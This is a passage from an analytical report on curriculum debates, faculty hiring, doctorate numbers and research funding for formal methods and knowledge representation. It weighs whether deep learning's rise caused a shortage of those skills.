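The campaign to make formal methods compulsory began in December 2022. Brijesh Dongol, who sat on the programming-languages committee for the CS2023 guidelines, told a meeting of Formal Methods Europe how little the draft contained on formal methods. The association contacted the chairs of the guidelines. Petre recalls that they asked whether every computer scientist needs to know formal methods, whether formal methods aren't just for safety-critical industries, and whether the existing teaching isn't adequate.

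Thirty-five authors responded by making the case for formal methods in a special issue of a journal. CS2023 includes a one-page summary of their case but does not make formal methods a separate knowledge area. The 2013 guidelines gave AI ten hours under the name Intelligent Systems, so Formal Methods Europe is mistaken in comparing this omission to AI's absence from those guidelines.

In *Does Every Computer Scientist Need to Know Formal Methods?*, Broy, Brucker and colleagues answer "yes, they do". They reject the view that a subject should be compulsory only if every graduate will use it at work. They argue that all students should understand how computers store and manage data, even though not all of them will work with databases. They also compare programmers with structural engineers, who are not allowed to work on a bridge unless they understand the relevant mathematics, even if they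 do not always use their most rigorous techniques.

Broy and colleagues propose that all students learn only the logical foundations and a few basic methods, and that those who specialise in a field also learn its specialised methods. They mention a course at Carnegie Mellon University in which students first design robot controllers that they believe are correct, and later design controllers that they prove correct. Students find bugs in their first designs despite having worked carefully, which teaches them why proof is useful.

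Ter Beek and colleagues describe three levels of expertise, which a program for calculating factorials can illustrate. To find the factorial of 5, the program multiplies 1 by 2, then by 3, 4 and 5. After each multiplication, the stored result is the factorial of the last number used. A student at the first level can explain in plain words why this fact makes the final answer right. At the second level, the student writes the fact as a logical formula but still argues informally. At the third, a verification tool such as Dafny checks the whole proof. Ter Beek and colleagues would teach the first two levels in existing courses without adding hours and leave the third optional.

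Valmari and Halttunen are more sceptical. In *How Important are Formal Methods and Formal Logic for Software Engineering Education?* (2025), they judge formal methods still too expensive for anything but specialised use. Experts took about four person-months to verify one highly optimised sorting program of about 900 lines, though they did find a fault that could keep the program running for ever. AI systems that write proofs weaken this objection, because much of the expense was human labour.

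Valmari and Halttunen's objection about specifications is harder to answer. A formal statement can be so far from the original idea that readers cannot tell whether the two match. Some sorting programs, for example, change a list only by swapping pairs of items. Swapping obviously cannot lose an item, and Valmari and Halttunen find this informal argument easier to trust than a formula stating that the output has the same items as the input. But the difficulty of reading specifications is also a reason to teach people to read and write them, since a machine-written proof is no use to someone who cannot tell what it proves.

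They also dispute the comparison with traditional engineering. Recalling tens of millions of cars to replace faulty air bags costs far more than sending a software update to as many phones, so software companies have less reason to get everything right before release. That is a fair description of most software, but not of systems whose failures do damage before anyone can send an update, which worry many alignment researchers.

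Valmari and Halttunen also review five surveys on the skills that software work requires. In a 2004 Finnish survey with 212 respondents, professionals rated the usefulness of topics from 1 to 5. Testing scored 3.7 and logic 2.7, but formal specification scored only 1.9 and formal program verification 1.6. These ratings suggest that it is enough for specialists to learn formal methods, in which case most students can spend their time on other topics.

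The same survey shows why planning degrees around such ratings is risky. Artificial intelligence scored 1.5, below formal verification. In a smaller survey, with 30 replies from English graduates, formal specification ranked as the most overtaught topic and AI came second. Working programmers knew what they used at the time, but they could not foresee which neglected subject would become important twenty years later. The Finnish respondents also tended to rate a topic as more useful if they had studied it properly, perhaps because people seldom use a method they never learned.

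The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Valmari and Halttunen favour less formal uses of the same ideas, such as programs that check their own assumptions as they run. They would spend less time teaching the rules of formal proof and more teaching how to express properties in logic. This is close to the first two levels. The main remaining disagreement is whether every degree should require separate teaching of formal methods.

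Formal Methods Europe is drafting a knowledge area to propose to ACM. Rounds of public comment and revision run from April 2026 to March 2028. Three of the eight proposed units concern specification and modelling and one concerns proof, which is a sensible balance if AI systems take over much of the proving. If the guidelines keep to their ten-year cycle, the next edition will appear around 2033. The first students to follow it will graduate several years after that, though individual universities can act sooner.

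If formal methods were added to the compulsory core, they would probably get only a few hours of teaching, since security has six and computer graphics has four. In that time students could learn what a specification is, and some might then choose an elective. People who can verify a real system would still have to come from advanced courses, doctoral programmes and long practice at work.

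## Doctorates, jobs and research money

The supply of specialists depends on the undergraduate syllabus, but also on which professors universities hire, how many doctorates they award and in which fields, what employers want, and who pays for the research. The most detailed figures come from North America. They cover AI well, but the main surveys have no separate yearly figures for formal methods, verification or knowledge representation, so the closest substitute is often the number of people outside AI.

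### Advertised academic posts

A professor may supervise doctoral students for thirty years, so hiring decisions affect the supply of a skill for a long time. Craig Wills, a computer scientist at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, counts the posts that computer science departments advertise each autumn. *Analysis of Current and Future Computer Science Needs via Advertised Faculty Searches* (Wills, 2023) found 423 institutions, nearly all in the United States, looking for 879 people for the 2024 season.

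Wills searched four job sites and a mailing list between August and mid-November 2023. He kept only tenured posts and tenure-track posts, which can become permanent. He divided each post equally among the fields named in its advertisement, so a post open to four fields counted as a quarter of a post in each. A fifth of the institutions advertised only "multiple positions" or similar. He counted four posts for each of these institutions that was among the hundred top-ranked graduate schools and three for each of the others. He then sorted the fields into 16 areas.

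Wills first counted posts starting in 2015 and found that departments most wanted people in big data, security, and systems and networking. By 2024 the largest area was the combined category of AI, data mining and machine learning, with 21% of posts, up from 18% a year earlier and the highest share in ten years. At private universities that award doctorates, its share was more than 30%.

*AI and Tech Roles Dominating Faculty Searches in Higher Education*, an article on the recruitment website Academic Jobs, puts AI's share of 588 posts for 2026 at 29%. It does not name its source, but the numbers are almost certainly Wills's, because it reports a 33% fall in posts since 2024, which matches the drop from his 879 to 588. Its claim that nearly half of the posts were in "AI-related fields" is misleading, because it seems to include the 21% in cybersecurity.

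The total number of posts was falling, so a rising AI share does not necessarily mean more AI posts. For 2023, Wills found 437 institutions seeking close to 1,000 people. The last two columns of this table give estimates of the number of posts in AI and in all other areas.

| Season | Institutions | Posts | AI share | AI posts (estimate) | Posts in other fields (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
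| 2023 | 437 | nearly 1,000 | 18% | 130 | 600 |
| 2024 | 423 | 879 | 21% | 130 | 510 |
| 2026 | 311 | 588 | 29% | 120 | 300 |

Wills calculates the shares only from posts whose advertisements name a field, which made up 73% of all posts in 2024. The estimates are based on the assumption that this proportion was the same in the other two seasons.

If these figures are roughly right, departments advertised about as many AI posts in 2026 as in 2023, and AI's share rose because the number of other posts fell by half. That fall probably looks steeper than it should because 2023 was a record year, and three seasons are too few to establish a trend. Universities also had reasons unrelated to AI to hire less. *April CRN 2025* (2025), an issue of the Computing Research Association's newsletter, describes a survey in which departments said that changes at federal agencies had affected their faculty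 searches.

### Formal methods and knowledge representation in the job advertisements

Wills puts formal methods, logic and verification in an area called Theory/Algorithms, along with algorithms, discrete mathematics and quantum computing. In 2024, this area had the third-largest share of posts at universities that award doctorates. That share is not a reliable measure of demand for verification skills, because it also includes posts for specialists in the other subjects, such as quantum computing.

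His chart of individual topics is more informative. It includes every topic with at least 1% of either the mentions or the posts. Quantum computing, computer games and virtual reality are on it, but formal methods, logic and verification are not. The advertisements mentioned topics 1,508 times, and 640 posts had a stated field, so each of the three missing topics had at most about 15 mentions and the equivalent of six posts. Together they had less than 3% of posts, compared with 21% for AI, data mining and machine learning.

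These figures set an upper limit on how often departments asked for the skills by name, but departments may have hired more people who have them. A department that wants a verification researcher can advertise in programming languages, software engineering or security, and many applicants in those fields prove things about programs. Without the same chart for every year since 2015, it is also impossible to say whether the three topics used to be more common.

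Knowledge representation is even harder to find, because none of the 16 areas has a topic with that name. Someone who builds ontologies would most likely apply for a post in "Artificial Intelligence", and hiring them would raise the AI share. The 29% for 2026 therefore does not measure deep learning alone, although the earlier evidence on what AI researchers publish suggests that deep learning accounts for most of it.

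### From advertisements to professors

The Computing Research Association's *Outcomes of Advertised Computer Science Faculty Searches for 2022* reports that 148 institutions filled 289 of the 379 posts they advertised, or 76%. A fifth of the institutions hired nobody, but among those that award doctorates, only a few percent hired nobody. Hiring at these universities, which train researchers, is therefore limited more often by the number of posts than by the number of applicants.

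Data on hiring by field are rare. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) offers some, from a study of 1,078 US computer science professors of Chinese descent. Nearly half of those newly appointed for 2024 were in AI, as many as in systems, theory and interdisciplinary work combined. Theory was the most unevenly spread of the four fields, with a Gini coefficient of 0.66 against 0.39 for AI, so students at many of the 108 universities in the study would have met few or none of these theorists. The sample may not represent other professors.

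New hires change the make-up of a department slowly. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, North American computing departments had 5,310 tenure-track professors in 2021 and hired 324 that year, about one for every sixteen already there. In the United States, the number of tenure-track computer science professors rose from 3,455 in 2011 to 4,482 in 2021. If departments had stopped hiring in formal methods in 2012, most of the people who taught it then could still have been teaching it several years later. A hiring slump that began in 2024 will take at least as long to affect what students can study.

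Industry hiring does not seem to have emptied these departments, at least up to 2021. They lost 303 members of staff that year, of whom 15.2% left for jobs outside universities, compared with 15.9% in 2011.

Counting the professors in each field would settle much of this. In *A Better Understanding of the Faculty Educating Computer Science Students*, Wills (2024) assembled public records on more than 16,000 people at nearly 550 institutions, including their titles, ranks and whether they mainly teach. The records do not include research fields. Adding those from personal web pages or publications would be laborious but feasible.

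### Doctorates

The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* is the latest edition of a yearly survey of North American departments that award doctorates in computing. To measure trends, the association follows 63 departments and schools that have answered every year since 2020. In 2025 they awarded a record 1,351 doctorates in computer science, 51% more than the 897 they awarded in 2020. All the departments that answered in 2025 awarded a total of 1,909.

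AI accounts for a growing share of computing doctorates. Stanford HAI calculated from earlier editions of the Taulbee Survey that 10.2% of new computer science doctorates were in AI in 2010, 14.9% in 2020 and 19.1% in 2021. For 2022–23, the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey Shows Record Number of Graduates and Strong Enrollment* (2024) reports that AI made up more than a quarter of all computing doctorates whose field was known, and Inside Higher Ed puts the figure at 28%.

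North American departments awarded about as many computer science doctorates in 2021 (1,893) as in 2012 (1,929), but AI's share rose from about 10.5% to 19.1%. AI doctorates therefore increased from roughly 200 to 360, while doctorates in all other fields fell by 11%, from roughly 1,730 to 1,530. This is modest support for an absolute decline, because the figure combines all the other fields and isn't adjusted for changes in how many departments answered the survey.

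A broader count suggests instead that the number of doctorates outside AI has grown. *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, puts the number of American computing doctorates at around 2,500 in 2013 and more than 3,900 in 2023. These figures include neighbouring fields such as computer engineering and computational science, and come from government records that cover far more universities. If 28% of the 2023 doctorates were in AI, about 2,800 were not, which is more than the total for 2013. The two series do not directly conflict, because much of the growth came after 2018 and the first series stops just as numbers were starting to rise.

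The recent growth has probably reversed the earlier fall. In 2020, if the association's 63 departments had the same mix of fields as the rest, about 760 of their 897 doctorates were outside AI. For fewer to have been outside AI in 2025, AI would have had to account for more than 43% of the 1,351 doctorates. The association says only that AI and machine learning had the largest share. A jump from 28% to 43% in two years is possible, given how fast the field has grown, but it would be much faster than any rise in the earlier figures.

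None of this shows how formal methods fared outside AI. In 2022–23 the largest specialities after AI were human-computer interaction, security, software engineering, and robotics and vision. Human-computer interaction and robotics were new to the top five, so some other fields have lost ground to subjects besides AI. Security and software engineering both include people who write specifications and proofs, but a doctorate in either may instead be based on interviews with programmers.

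### Fewer new students

The record number of doctorates reflects admissions several years ago. The 63 departments admitted 1,714 new doctoral students in computer science in 2021. In 2025 they admitted 1,446, which was 15% fewer than in 2024 but 18% more than in 2020. The Computing Research Association expects the number of doctorates to be at or near its peak.

The intake fell even though international applications to these departments rose by 88% between 2022 and 2025, and domestic ones by 44%. The National Academies report that doctoral programmes would take more students if they had the money and the professors to train them. People who earned computing doctorates in 2023 had taken a median of seven years from the start of graduate school, so most of the smaller 2025 intake will graduate in the early 2030s. Formal methods will also have fewer new doctoral graduates then, unless it takes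 a larger share of that intake.

New enrolment in computer science also fell in 2025 by 12.9% for bachelor's degrees and 10.3% for master's degrees in the departments that the Computing Research Association tracks. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling*, which covers American institutions of every type, reports falls of between 3.6% and 14.0% in autumn 2025, while total enrolment in higher education grew by 1.0%. The decline in computer science continued into spring 2026, while total undergraduate enrolment rose.

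For most of the period since 2012, rapid growth in computer science protected its smaller specialities. Now that the field is shrinking, they can lose people even if their share of it holds steady. The loss may be smaller than the enrolment figures suggest. If some students stayed away because they expected programming jobs to be scarce, they were perhaps never likely to choose an elective in proof.

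### What employers want

Industry hires most new PhD graduates in computing, and the move to industry has been fastest in AI. In 2011, 40.9% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry and 41.6% in universities, according to Stanford HAI. By 2021, 65.4% went to industry and 28.2% to universities. The number going to universities still rose, from about 64 to 84, because there were many more new AI PhDs.

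Computing as a whole looks similar. The Computing Research Association found that, among American doctorates from the 63 departments whose employment was known, industry's share fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025. Among all 2025 graduates whose employment was known, 0.7% were unemployed. The true rate could be higher, because over a quarter of all 2025 graduates had unknown outcomes and unemployed graduates may be less likely to tell their old department.

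Someone with a doctorate in formal methods who joins a company is no longer available to teach, but may become more skilled through practice. The move reduces the supply of skills only if the person stops using them. Garavel and colleagues observed this at companies that reassigned formal-methods engineers to AI. Finding out how common it is would require surveys of the same people over many years.

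Amazon is the clearest example of a company that employs such people. Every request to its cloud service, such as one to read a stored file, goes through a program called the authorization engine, which decides whether the customer has given permission. An error could expose private data or lock customers out of their own systems. Over four years, Amazon's engineers rewrote the engine in Dafny, the verification language mentioned earlier as a teaching tool, and proved that the code meets its specification. They deployed the new version in 2024.

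The project suggests that verification can pay for itself commercially even where no regulator requires it. It also shows how much time such work took before AI systems could write most of the proofs. An engine with millions of users has to keep behaving as they expect, so the specification must describe what the old program did, including any oddities that customers rely on. Finding out what it did is separate from proving the code correct, so better proof tools do not remove that work.

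In 2025 and 2026, chip makers, cloud companies besides Amazon, AI laboratories and startups that build AI systems for writing proofs were also hiring specialists in verification or in the proof assistant Lean. Chip makers have long had reason to hire them, because a software update cannot correct a faulty circuit. The AI companies' interest is newer, and it means that the deep learning boom now creates some demand for the skills that critics say it crowds out. To tell whether there is a shortage, one would also need to know how long the vacancies stay open, how many qualified people apply and whether pay is rising faster than for other programmers.

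The National Academies faced the same difficulty for computing as a whole, and concluded that nobody can measure the gap between supply and demand with existing data. They judged from hiring results and expert testimony that the supply of people with doctorates was largely keeping up with demand at leading universities and in industrial research, but not at universities that focus on teaching or in national security.

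The national security shortage may affect verification more than most fields, since military agencies have been among its steadiest customers. These government jobs often require American citizenship. In 2022, 58% of new computing PhDs in the United States held temporary visas, so at most 42% could have been eligible for jobs with that requirement. An AI safety organisation without that restriction could recruit from the whole group if it could obtain the necessary work visas.

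### Research money

Grants pay for doctoral students' time, so a field that wins few grants trains few people. According to Stanford HAI, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) supplied 34.9% of American computer science departments' external funding in 2021. DARPA supplied 8.8%, other defence agencies 20.3% and industry 12.1%. NSF's share had fallen since 2003, and industry and the National Institutes of Health had made up part of the difference.

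Companies paid for about an eighth of the university research in these figures, which limits how far they can have redirected it through grants alone. NSF and the defence agencies, which have both funded verification for decades, paid for nearly two thirds. But the figures are broken down by funder, not by subject, and public agencies can move money to fashionable subjects as readily as companies can. The figures also leave out what companies spend in their own laboratories.

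Research money has also become less evenly spread. In 2011 the median departments at private and public universities spent about the same amount of outside money on computing research. By 2021 the median was $9.7 million at private universities and $5.7 million at public ones. The private universities, whose departments had the most to spend, also concentrated most on AI when they hired for 2024.

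Programmes for formal methods are much smaller than those for AI. NSF's Formal Methods in the Field programme funded teams that included a formal-methods researcher and a specialist in another area, such as networks or machine learning. Its main research awards were worth up to $750,000. NSF's national AI research institutes each received about $20 million over five years, enough for 26 of those awards. The comparison is a little unfair because an institute may involve dozens of researchers and a single award only a few, but an institute can also support many more doctoral students than a small team can.

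DARPA has a longer record in the field. Its HACMS programme, which began in 2012, used formal methods to protect the software of vehicles, including an unmanned helicopter, against hackers. A later programme, PROVERS, aims to produce proof tools that engineers can use without specialist training. If it succeeds, defence contractors will need fewer experts for each system they verify. Over the same period, DARPA spent far more on AI. In 2018 it announced an AI campaign worth more than $2 billion.

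Britain's government research funder put £33 million into a programme on trustworthy autonomous systems, with verification as one of several themes. The country's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop mathematical guarantees for AI systems. Australia's national science agency, by contrast, disbanded the group that had verified the seL4 kernel.

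Formal methods gets a small part of public research money, but some of the newest money exists because of worries about AI and would probably not have reached the field otherwise. There is no continuous series of figures on formal-methods grants that would allow a comparison with the years before 2012. Short programmes may be a poor way to maintain a skill, because a doctorate can outlast a four-year grant, and a student who is halfway through when the money ends may have to change subject.

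American funding became less predictable in January 2025, when the National Science Foundation (NSF) froze its grant reviews. A freeze affects every field that depends on the foundation, but companies can continue AI research in their own laboratories. Fewer companies employ formal methods researchers, and probably fewer still employ researchers in knowledge representation.

### Which numbers have fallen

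In the available series, the answer depends on the period and on whether one looks at shares or numbers. Several entries in this table are the estimates calculated above.

| Series | Period | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised US posts outside AI | 2023–2026 | Fell from 82% to 71% | Fell by about half |
| North American computer science doctorates outside AI | 2012–2021 | Fell from about 90% to 81% | Fell by about 11% |
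| US computing doctorates outside AI, broadly defined | 2013–2023 | Fell | Rose |
| New AI doctors taking academic jobs | 2011–2021 | Fell from 42% to 28% | Rose from about 64 to 84 |
| New computer science doctoral students, all fields | 2024–2025 | Does not apply | Fell by 15% |
| Posts, doctorates or grants in formal methods, verification or knowledge representation | Any | No series | No series |

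The evidence suggests that in the decade after 2012, the fields outside AI declined relative to AI but had no lasting fall in absolute numbers. Since about 2024 the number of posts and new students has fallen, mainly because universities are hiring and admitting fewer people across computing. It is unknown whether specialists in formal methods and knowledge representation did better or worse than the average for fields outside AI, and the second premise depends on the answer.

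Much of the missing evidence would be easy to gather. Wills already records every topic that the advertisements name, so yearly counts for "formal methods", "verification" and "logic" could be made from the existing data. Dissertation titles and abstracts would give a rough count of doctorates in each subject, and grant databases would give a count of awards. Tracing where graduates of the larger verification groups work ten years later would take more effort, but it would show how many still use the skill or could return to it.

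## Whether deep learning caused the shortage

If one of these specialities has shrunk, deep learning may not be the reason. A convincing argument that deep learning caused the decline would need evidence that the decline came after deep learning took off, an explanation of how it drew people away, and some reason to think that other explanations fit the facts less well.

The timing of the decline can mislead about how much deep learning contributed to it. Suppose universities trained 100 specialists a year in 1990, 60 in 2011 and 50 in 2021. Four fifths of the fall came before deep learning. But if the number would have recovered to 70 by 2021 without deep learning, then deep learning reduced it by 20 a year, twice the drop since 2011. Nobody can observe what would have happened without deep learning, so any estimate of its effect depends heavily on how well rival explanations account for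 the shortage.

The two fields need separate answers, because only knowledge representation was a direct rival to neural networks.

### The collapse of expert systems

Expert systems were the great commercial success of knowledge representation. MYCIN diagnosed infectious blood diseases with 600 rules, and XCON helped customers of the computer maker DEC configure their machines. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) describes how large companies set up AI teams in the 1980s and the market then suddenly collapsed. The systems had become extremely complex but still performed poorly. Vendors also had to sell their customers LISP machines, expensive workstations for running AI programs, just as ordinary personal computers were becoming popular. By the early 1990s symbolic AI was so weak that researchers had almost stopped using the term.

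Some of the trouble came from knowledge representation itself. In classical logic, a conclusion still follows however many facts one adds, but in everyday reasoning a new fact can overturn it. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety can fly, but withdraws that conclusion after learning that Tweety is a penguin. Delgrande, Glimm and colleagues (2023) concede in *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, a manifesto from a workshop of specialists, that the field arguably still cannot fully handle statements such as "birds normally fly". They add that reasoning from explicit knowledge often takes too much computation, and that collecting the knowledge can be a serious obstacle. Expert systems ran into these problems long before 2012.

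Statistical methods took over much of the work. Cardon and colleagues date an important change to the early 1990s, when researchers had more data but less of it was neatly labelled. Learning programs had often searched for a readable hypothesis, such as a decision tree, but increasingly they just adjusted numbers to reduce error. This worked better but made the results harder to understand. Neural networks were out of favour for much of this period, so they cannot have caused most of the early decline in the supply of skills.

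Cardon and colleagues dated the reversal by comparing citations in about 65,500 publications on symbolic AI and 106,300 on neural networks from Web of Science, a database of research papers. Symbolic work led from the mid-1960s until the early 1990s, and neural networks were clearly ahead from the mid-1990s.

That second date is uncertain. The collection runs to February 2018, so some of the credit given to neural-network papers from the 1990s may come from papers written after 2012. This would explain why neural networks lead in years when, by the same account, conferences were rejecting papers about them. The search terms for symbolic AI included "expert system" and "Prolog" but not "ontology" or "description logic", so they probably missed much of the later work in knowledge representation.

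The research community also survived the market's collapse. KR, the main knowledge representation conference, started in 1989. Its submissions rose from 172 in 2000 to 251 in 2008, according to *KR 2024*, a page on the conference statistics website MyHuiban. The losses around 1990 therefore seem to have been mainly at companies, where staff had interviewed experts and turned the experts' knowledge into rules. Those losses are still relevant to the second premise, because people who write rules for working systems learn things that researchers may not.

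### Knowledge representation after 2012

Delgrande and colleagues blame machine learning for more recent losses. They write that its successes have overshadowed knowledge representation, and that the field therefore has fewer open academic posts and attracts fewer students and researchers. They would be among the first to notice such a change, but they give no figures. They also wrote the manifesto partly to promote their field, and elsewhere in it they say that the field "continues to grow and thrive".

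They identify other problems that machine learning did not create. When they wrote, the main textbook on knowledge representation was nearly 20 years old. Many computer scientists regard the field as highly theoretical and short of practical uses. The KR conference expected papers of nine or ten pages, while other AI conferences usually asked for five or six. The longer format may have put off people with new results to report.

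Delgrande and colleagues report that research in knowledge representation is strongest in Europe, and suggest that the success of machine learning might explain the imbalance. If AI companies drew people away, the field should be weaker in North America, where those companies hire most. But Europe may have been ahead before deep learning became dominant. When the fashionable topics in computing were still big data and the cloud, Helmut Veith, a professor in Vienna, told a panel described in Semiconductor Engineering's *Do Students Need More Formal Education?* that Europe had many people teaching logic and that bachelor's degrees there included compulsory courses in the area.

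Paper counts do not suggest that researchers are leaving knowledge representation. The KR conference accepted 69 papers in 2008, when it met every second year. It now meets every year, and *KR and FLoC Early Registration open until May 15* (Potyka, 2026) reports 124 accepted papers for 2026, more than three times as many per year. The comparison is rough because the 2026 papers were spread over four tracks, some of which may have had no equivalent in 2008, and because the 2026 conference was part of a larger gathering of logic conferences, which may have attracted extra submissions.

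The relative decline is easier to see. The five leading AI conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban cover accepted about 160 papers in 2025 for every paper KR accepted in 2026. Some of those papers also concern knowledge representation, but a student choosing a subject could easily tell which field was bigger.

### Older obstacles to formal methods

There is little evidence that companies moved formal-methods engineers to AI, mainly the observation by Garavel and colleagues, who gave no figures. Some of the experts they surveyed felt that formal methods were under pressure from AI and machine learning as research topics. But the fashions that experts blamed for universities' neglect of formal methods included "heuristic and agile approaches" (agile software development works in short cycles).

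Complaints about formal methods are also much older than deep learning. In 1990 the software engineer Anthony Hall published an article disputing seven "myths" about them, including that they required highly trained mathematicians and made software more expensive to develop. These beliefs were common enough to need an answer. In the Finnish survey of 2004 described earlier, professionals rated formal verification among the less useful things they could have studied. Interest in how formal methods fared in industry continued, and Garavel and colleagues mention a 2009 review that covered 20 earlier surveys on the subject.

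Students also had a low opinion of formal methods, according to teachers' reports from 2006 and 2009 cited in *Rooting Formal Methods within Higher Education Curricula for Computer Science* (Cerone, Roggenbach and colleagues, 2020). The teachers said this was largely because the students' other courses hardly mentioned formal methods. Other work from those years found that students considered the methods unsuitable for real software engineering or an "additional burden".

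Cerone and colleagues attribute part of the problem to a change in students' first programming language. In the late 1980s this was often Pascal, a small language with a precise grammar that textbooks set out in diagrams. Courses taught students to check preconditions, and some universities had room for a course on proving programs correct. Around 2000, Java replaced Pascal as the usual teaching language. Java is much larger, with a specification that is now 800 pages long, so teachers relied more on examples. They also had to cover testing and new ways of organising software, which left less time for formal methods.

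Cerone and colleagues describe their evidence as anecdotal, and a change of language can hardly explain everything. But it does show how formal methods could lose time in a degree for reasons unrelated to AI. They give AI a smaller role. They suspect that "coolness" may matter most in how students see a subject, and one of their examples is AlphaZero, a game-playing program based on deep learning. AI may therefore have made an unpopular subject look even less attractive.

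Specialists mostly attribute the low industrial use of formal methods to the difficulties of the methods. Garavel and colleagues offered their experts 17 possible reasons. Lack of training came first, but 66.9% also chose the limitations of academic tools and 63.8% the steep learning curve. Only 26.9% thought cost was a barrier. None of the 17 reasons mentioned competition from AI, so the ranking cannot show that such competition was unimportant. Respondents could add other reasons, but most of those who did repeated ones already on the list.

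Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, argued on the panel that industry's lack of interest explained the lack of teaching. He said companies would overcome the barriers if formal methods were compelling enough. He compared them with synthesis, the software that turns a description of a chip into a circuit. Every chip company uses synthesis, and Vardi did not think the amount of teaching had anything to do with that.

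The other panellists' experience partly supports Vardi. Jason Baumgartner said that IBM had about ten people developing formal tools and hundreds using them, most of whom had no background in formal methods. Vigyan Singhal's verification company had hired about 20 new graduates, some of them chemical or mechanical engineers. But Semiconductor Engineering reports that a study of mainly aerospace companies had found education to be the biggest barrier. Vardi's account and the study's finding could both be right if weak demand discourages teaching and the resulting shortage of graduates discourages companies from trying the methods. Such a cycle could start and continue without deep learning, though deep learning could make the cycle harder to break.

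Verification research is an active field, judging by its conferences. *Computer Aided Verification* (2025), the proceedings of one of the main ones, contains 79 papers chosen from 305 submissions. FMCAD (2025), a smaller conference that grew out of chip design, accepted 27 of 64. Establishing whether the field has grown would require comparable figures from before 2012.

Another reason for caution is that some researchers who move into AI continue to use formal methods, and may pass them on to people who would otherwise never have come across them. Both invited talks at the main 2025 FMCAD conference, for example, were about large language models, one on generating programs and the other on verifying them.

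### Advantages of the leading method

Once a method is ahead, it can attract people for reasons other than its merits, such as hardware that suits it. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and graphics chips, developed for video games, can do many of these multiplications at once. Cardon and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment in which graphics chips trained a network up to 70 times faster. Logical reasoning gains much less from these chips, because a program that tries one possibility, fails and backtracks cannot easily do thousands of identical calculations in parallel.

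In a 2020 essay, "The Hardware Lottery", the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Success then attracts more investment. Companies now design chips specifically for neural networks, so a researcher with a different idea has to make it work on hardware designed for another purpose.

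The hardware lottery can explain why neural networks overtook other learning methods around 2012, but it explains the earlier decline of expert systems less well. Expert systems had their own specialised machines, and the market for those machines collapsed when cheaper computers could do similar work.

Money is another advantage. In 2021, companies around the world spent more than $340 billion on AI, while American government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion. The first figure covers the whole world and the second only one country, and much of the companies' spending was probably not on research. But other figures also suggest that companies have more resources. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. In image recognition, their models were on average 29 times as large as those from universities. Canada's national computing service for researchers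 could meet only about a fifth of the demand for graphics chips.

Companies also hired more AI researchers from universities. The number of AI professors leaving American universities for industry grew eightfold in a little over a decade after 2006. But some of this move to industry started before deep learning. The share of new AI PhDs going to industry was 21% in 2004 and had nearly doubled by 2011. If the figures for different years are comparable, nearly half of the increase from 2004 to 2021 came before the 2012 ImageNet contest.

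The effect on formal methods is harder to judge. High pay for AI researchers could tempt a doctoral student to change subject, but a university group that cannot afford to train large models can still write specifications and proofs on ordinary computers. The cost of deep learning may therefore have kept some academics in other fields, or even encouraged others to move into them.

Papers in a growing field also receive more citations on average. Suppose every paper cites 30 papers, all published in the same field the year before. If the field publishes the same number of papers each year, the average paper receives 30 citations. If the field doubles every year, the average paper receives 60, because twice as many papers are citing the previous year's work. The papers are no better, but a hiring committee that compares citation counts will tend to prefer their authors. Formal methods and knowledge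 representation are at a disadvantage in such comparisons even if they are growing steadily.

Funding, equipment and prestige can delay the fall of a method that disappoints people, but they do not always prevent it. Between 1964 and 1974, according to Cardon and colleagues, a small group at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the money that the American defence research agency and the Air Force granted for AI. The group worked on symbolic AI and had access to computers that few others could use, but symbolic AI still lost its lead.

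### Whether deep learning simply worked better

A simpler explanation is that researchers moved to deep learning because it gave better results. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known argument of this kind in a 2019 essay called "The Bitter Lesson". He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Researchers who build in what they know about chess or speech make progress at first, but their programs then plateau, and a method with less built-in knowledge overtakes them as computers get faster.

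The ImageNet result fits this pattern. A computer-vision researcher whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed recalled that the three best rival programs had error rates between 27% and 28%. Those programs had taken years of careful engineering, but the neural network's error rate was about 17%. Researchers who changed methods after such a result were responding to evidence as well as fashion.

Koch and Peterson also consider computing power important, but they argue that deep learning took over because it benefited uniquely from large datasets and faster machines, and "not because of any major intellectual advancement". Sutton thinks the ability to benefit from more computing is exactly what makes a method good, while Hooker thinks that ability partly depends on which machines happen to exist. Their disagreement affects whether the change was a mistake, but on either account deep learning drew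 people away from other methods.

Sutton's argument is a serious objection to systems that depend on people writing down everything the program should know, but a much weaker one to formal verification. Sutton counted search as well as learning among the methods that benefit from computing power, and solvers and model checkers work largely by search. In 2016, three computer scientists used a solver to prove that however one divides the positive whole numbers into two groups, at least one group contains three numbers such as 3, 4 and 5, where the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third. The formal proof filled 200 terabytes and, as Sutton would expect, owed its success to computing power.

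"Better" here meant more accurate, because the benchmarks measured accuracy. Each researcher who switched may have made a sensible choice, but the field could still have lost skills that later became useful for a different purpose.

### How much deep learning explains

Deep learning was probably a real but secondary cause of the decline of knowledge representation. It cannot have caused companies to lose their expert-systems teams, or the shift to statistics, because both came earlier. An effect after 2012 is more plausible, because the two fields shared departments, and a university that gave an AI post to a deep-learning researcher could not give it to someone who worked on logic. This agrees with what Delgrande and colleagues report about posts and students. But the conference's growth makes a large fall in the number of active researchers unlikely, and the field might have remained small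 even without deep learning because some of its central problems are hard.

Deep learning explains little of the shortage of formal methods skills that existed by 2020. Difficult tools, crowded degree programs and limited commercial demand all existed before 2012 and are enough to explain why so few engineers learned the subject. Competition from AI has probably made recruitment harder since then. Measuring how much harder would require employment records or interviews with people who left the field.

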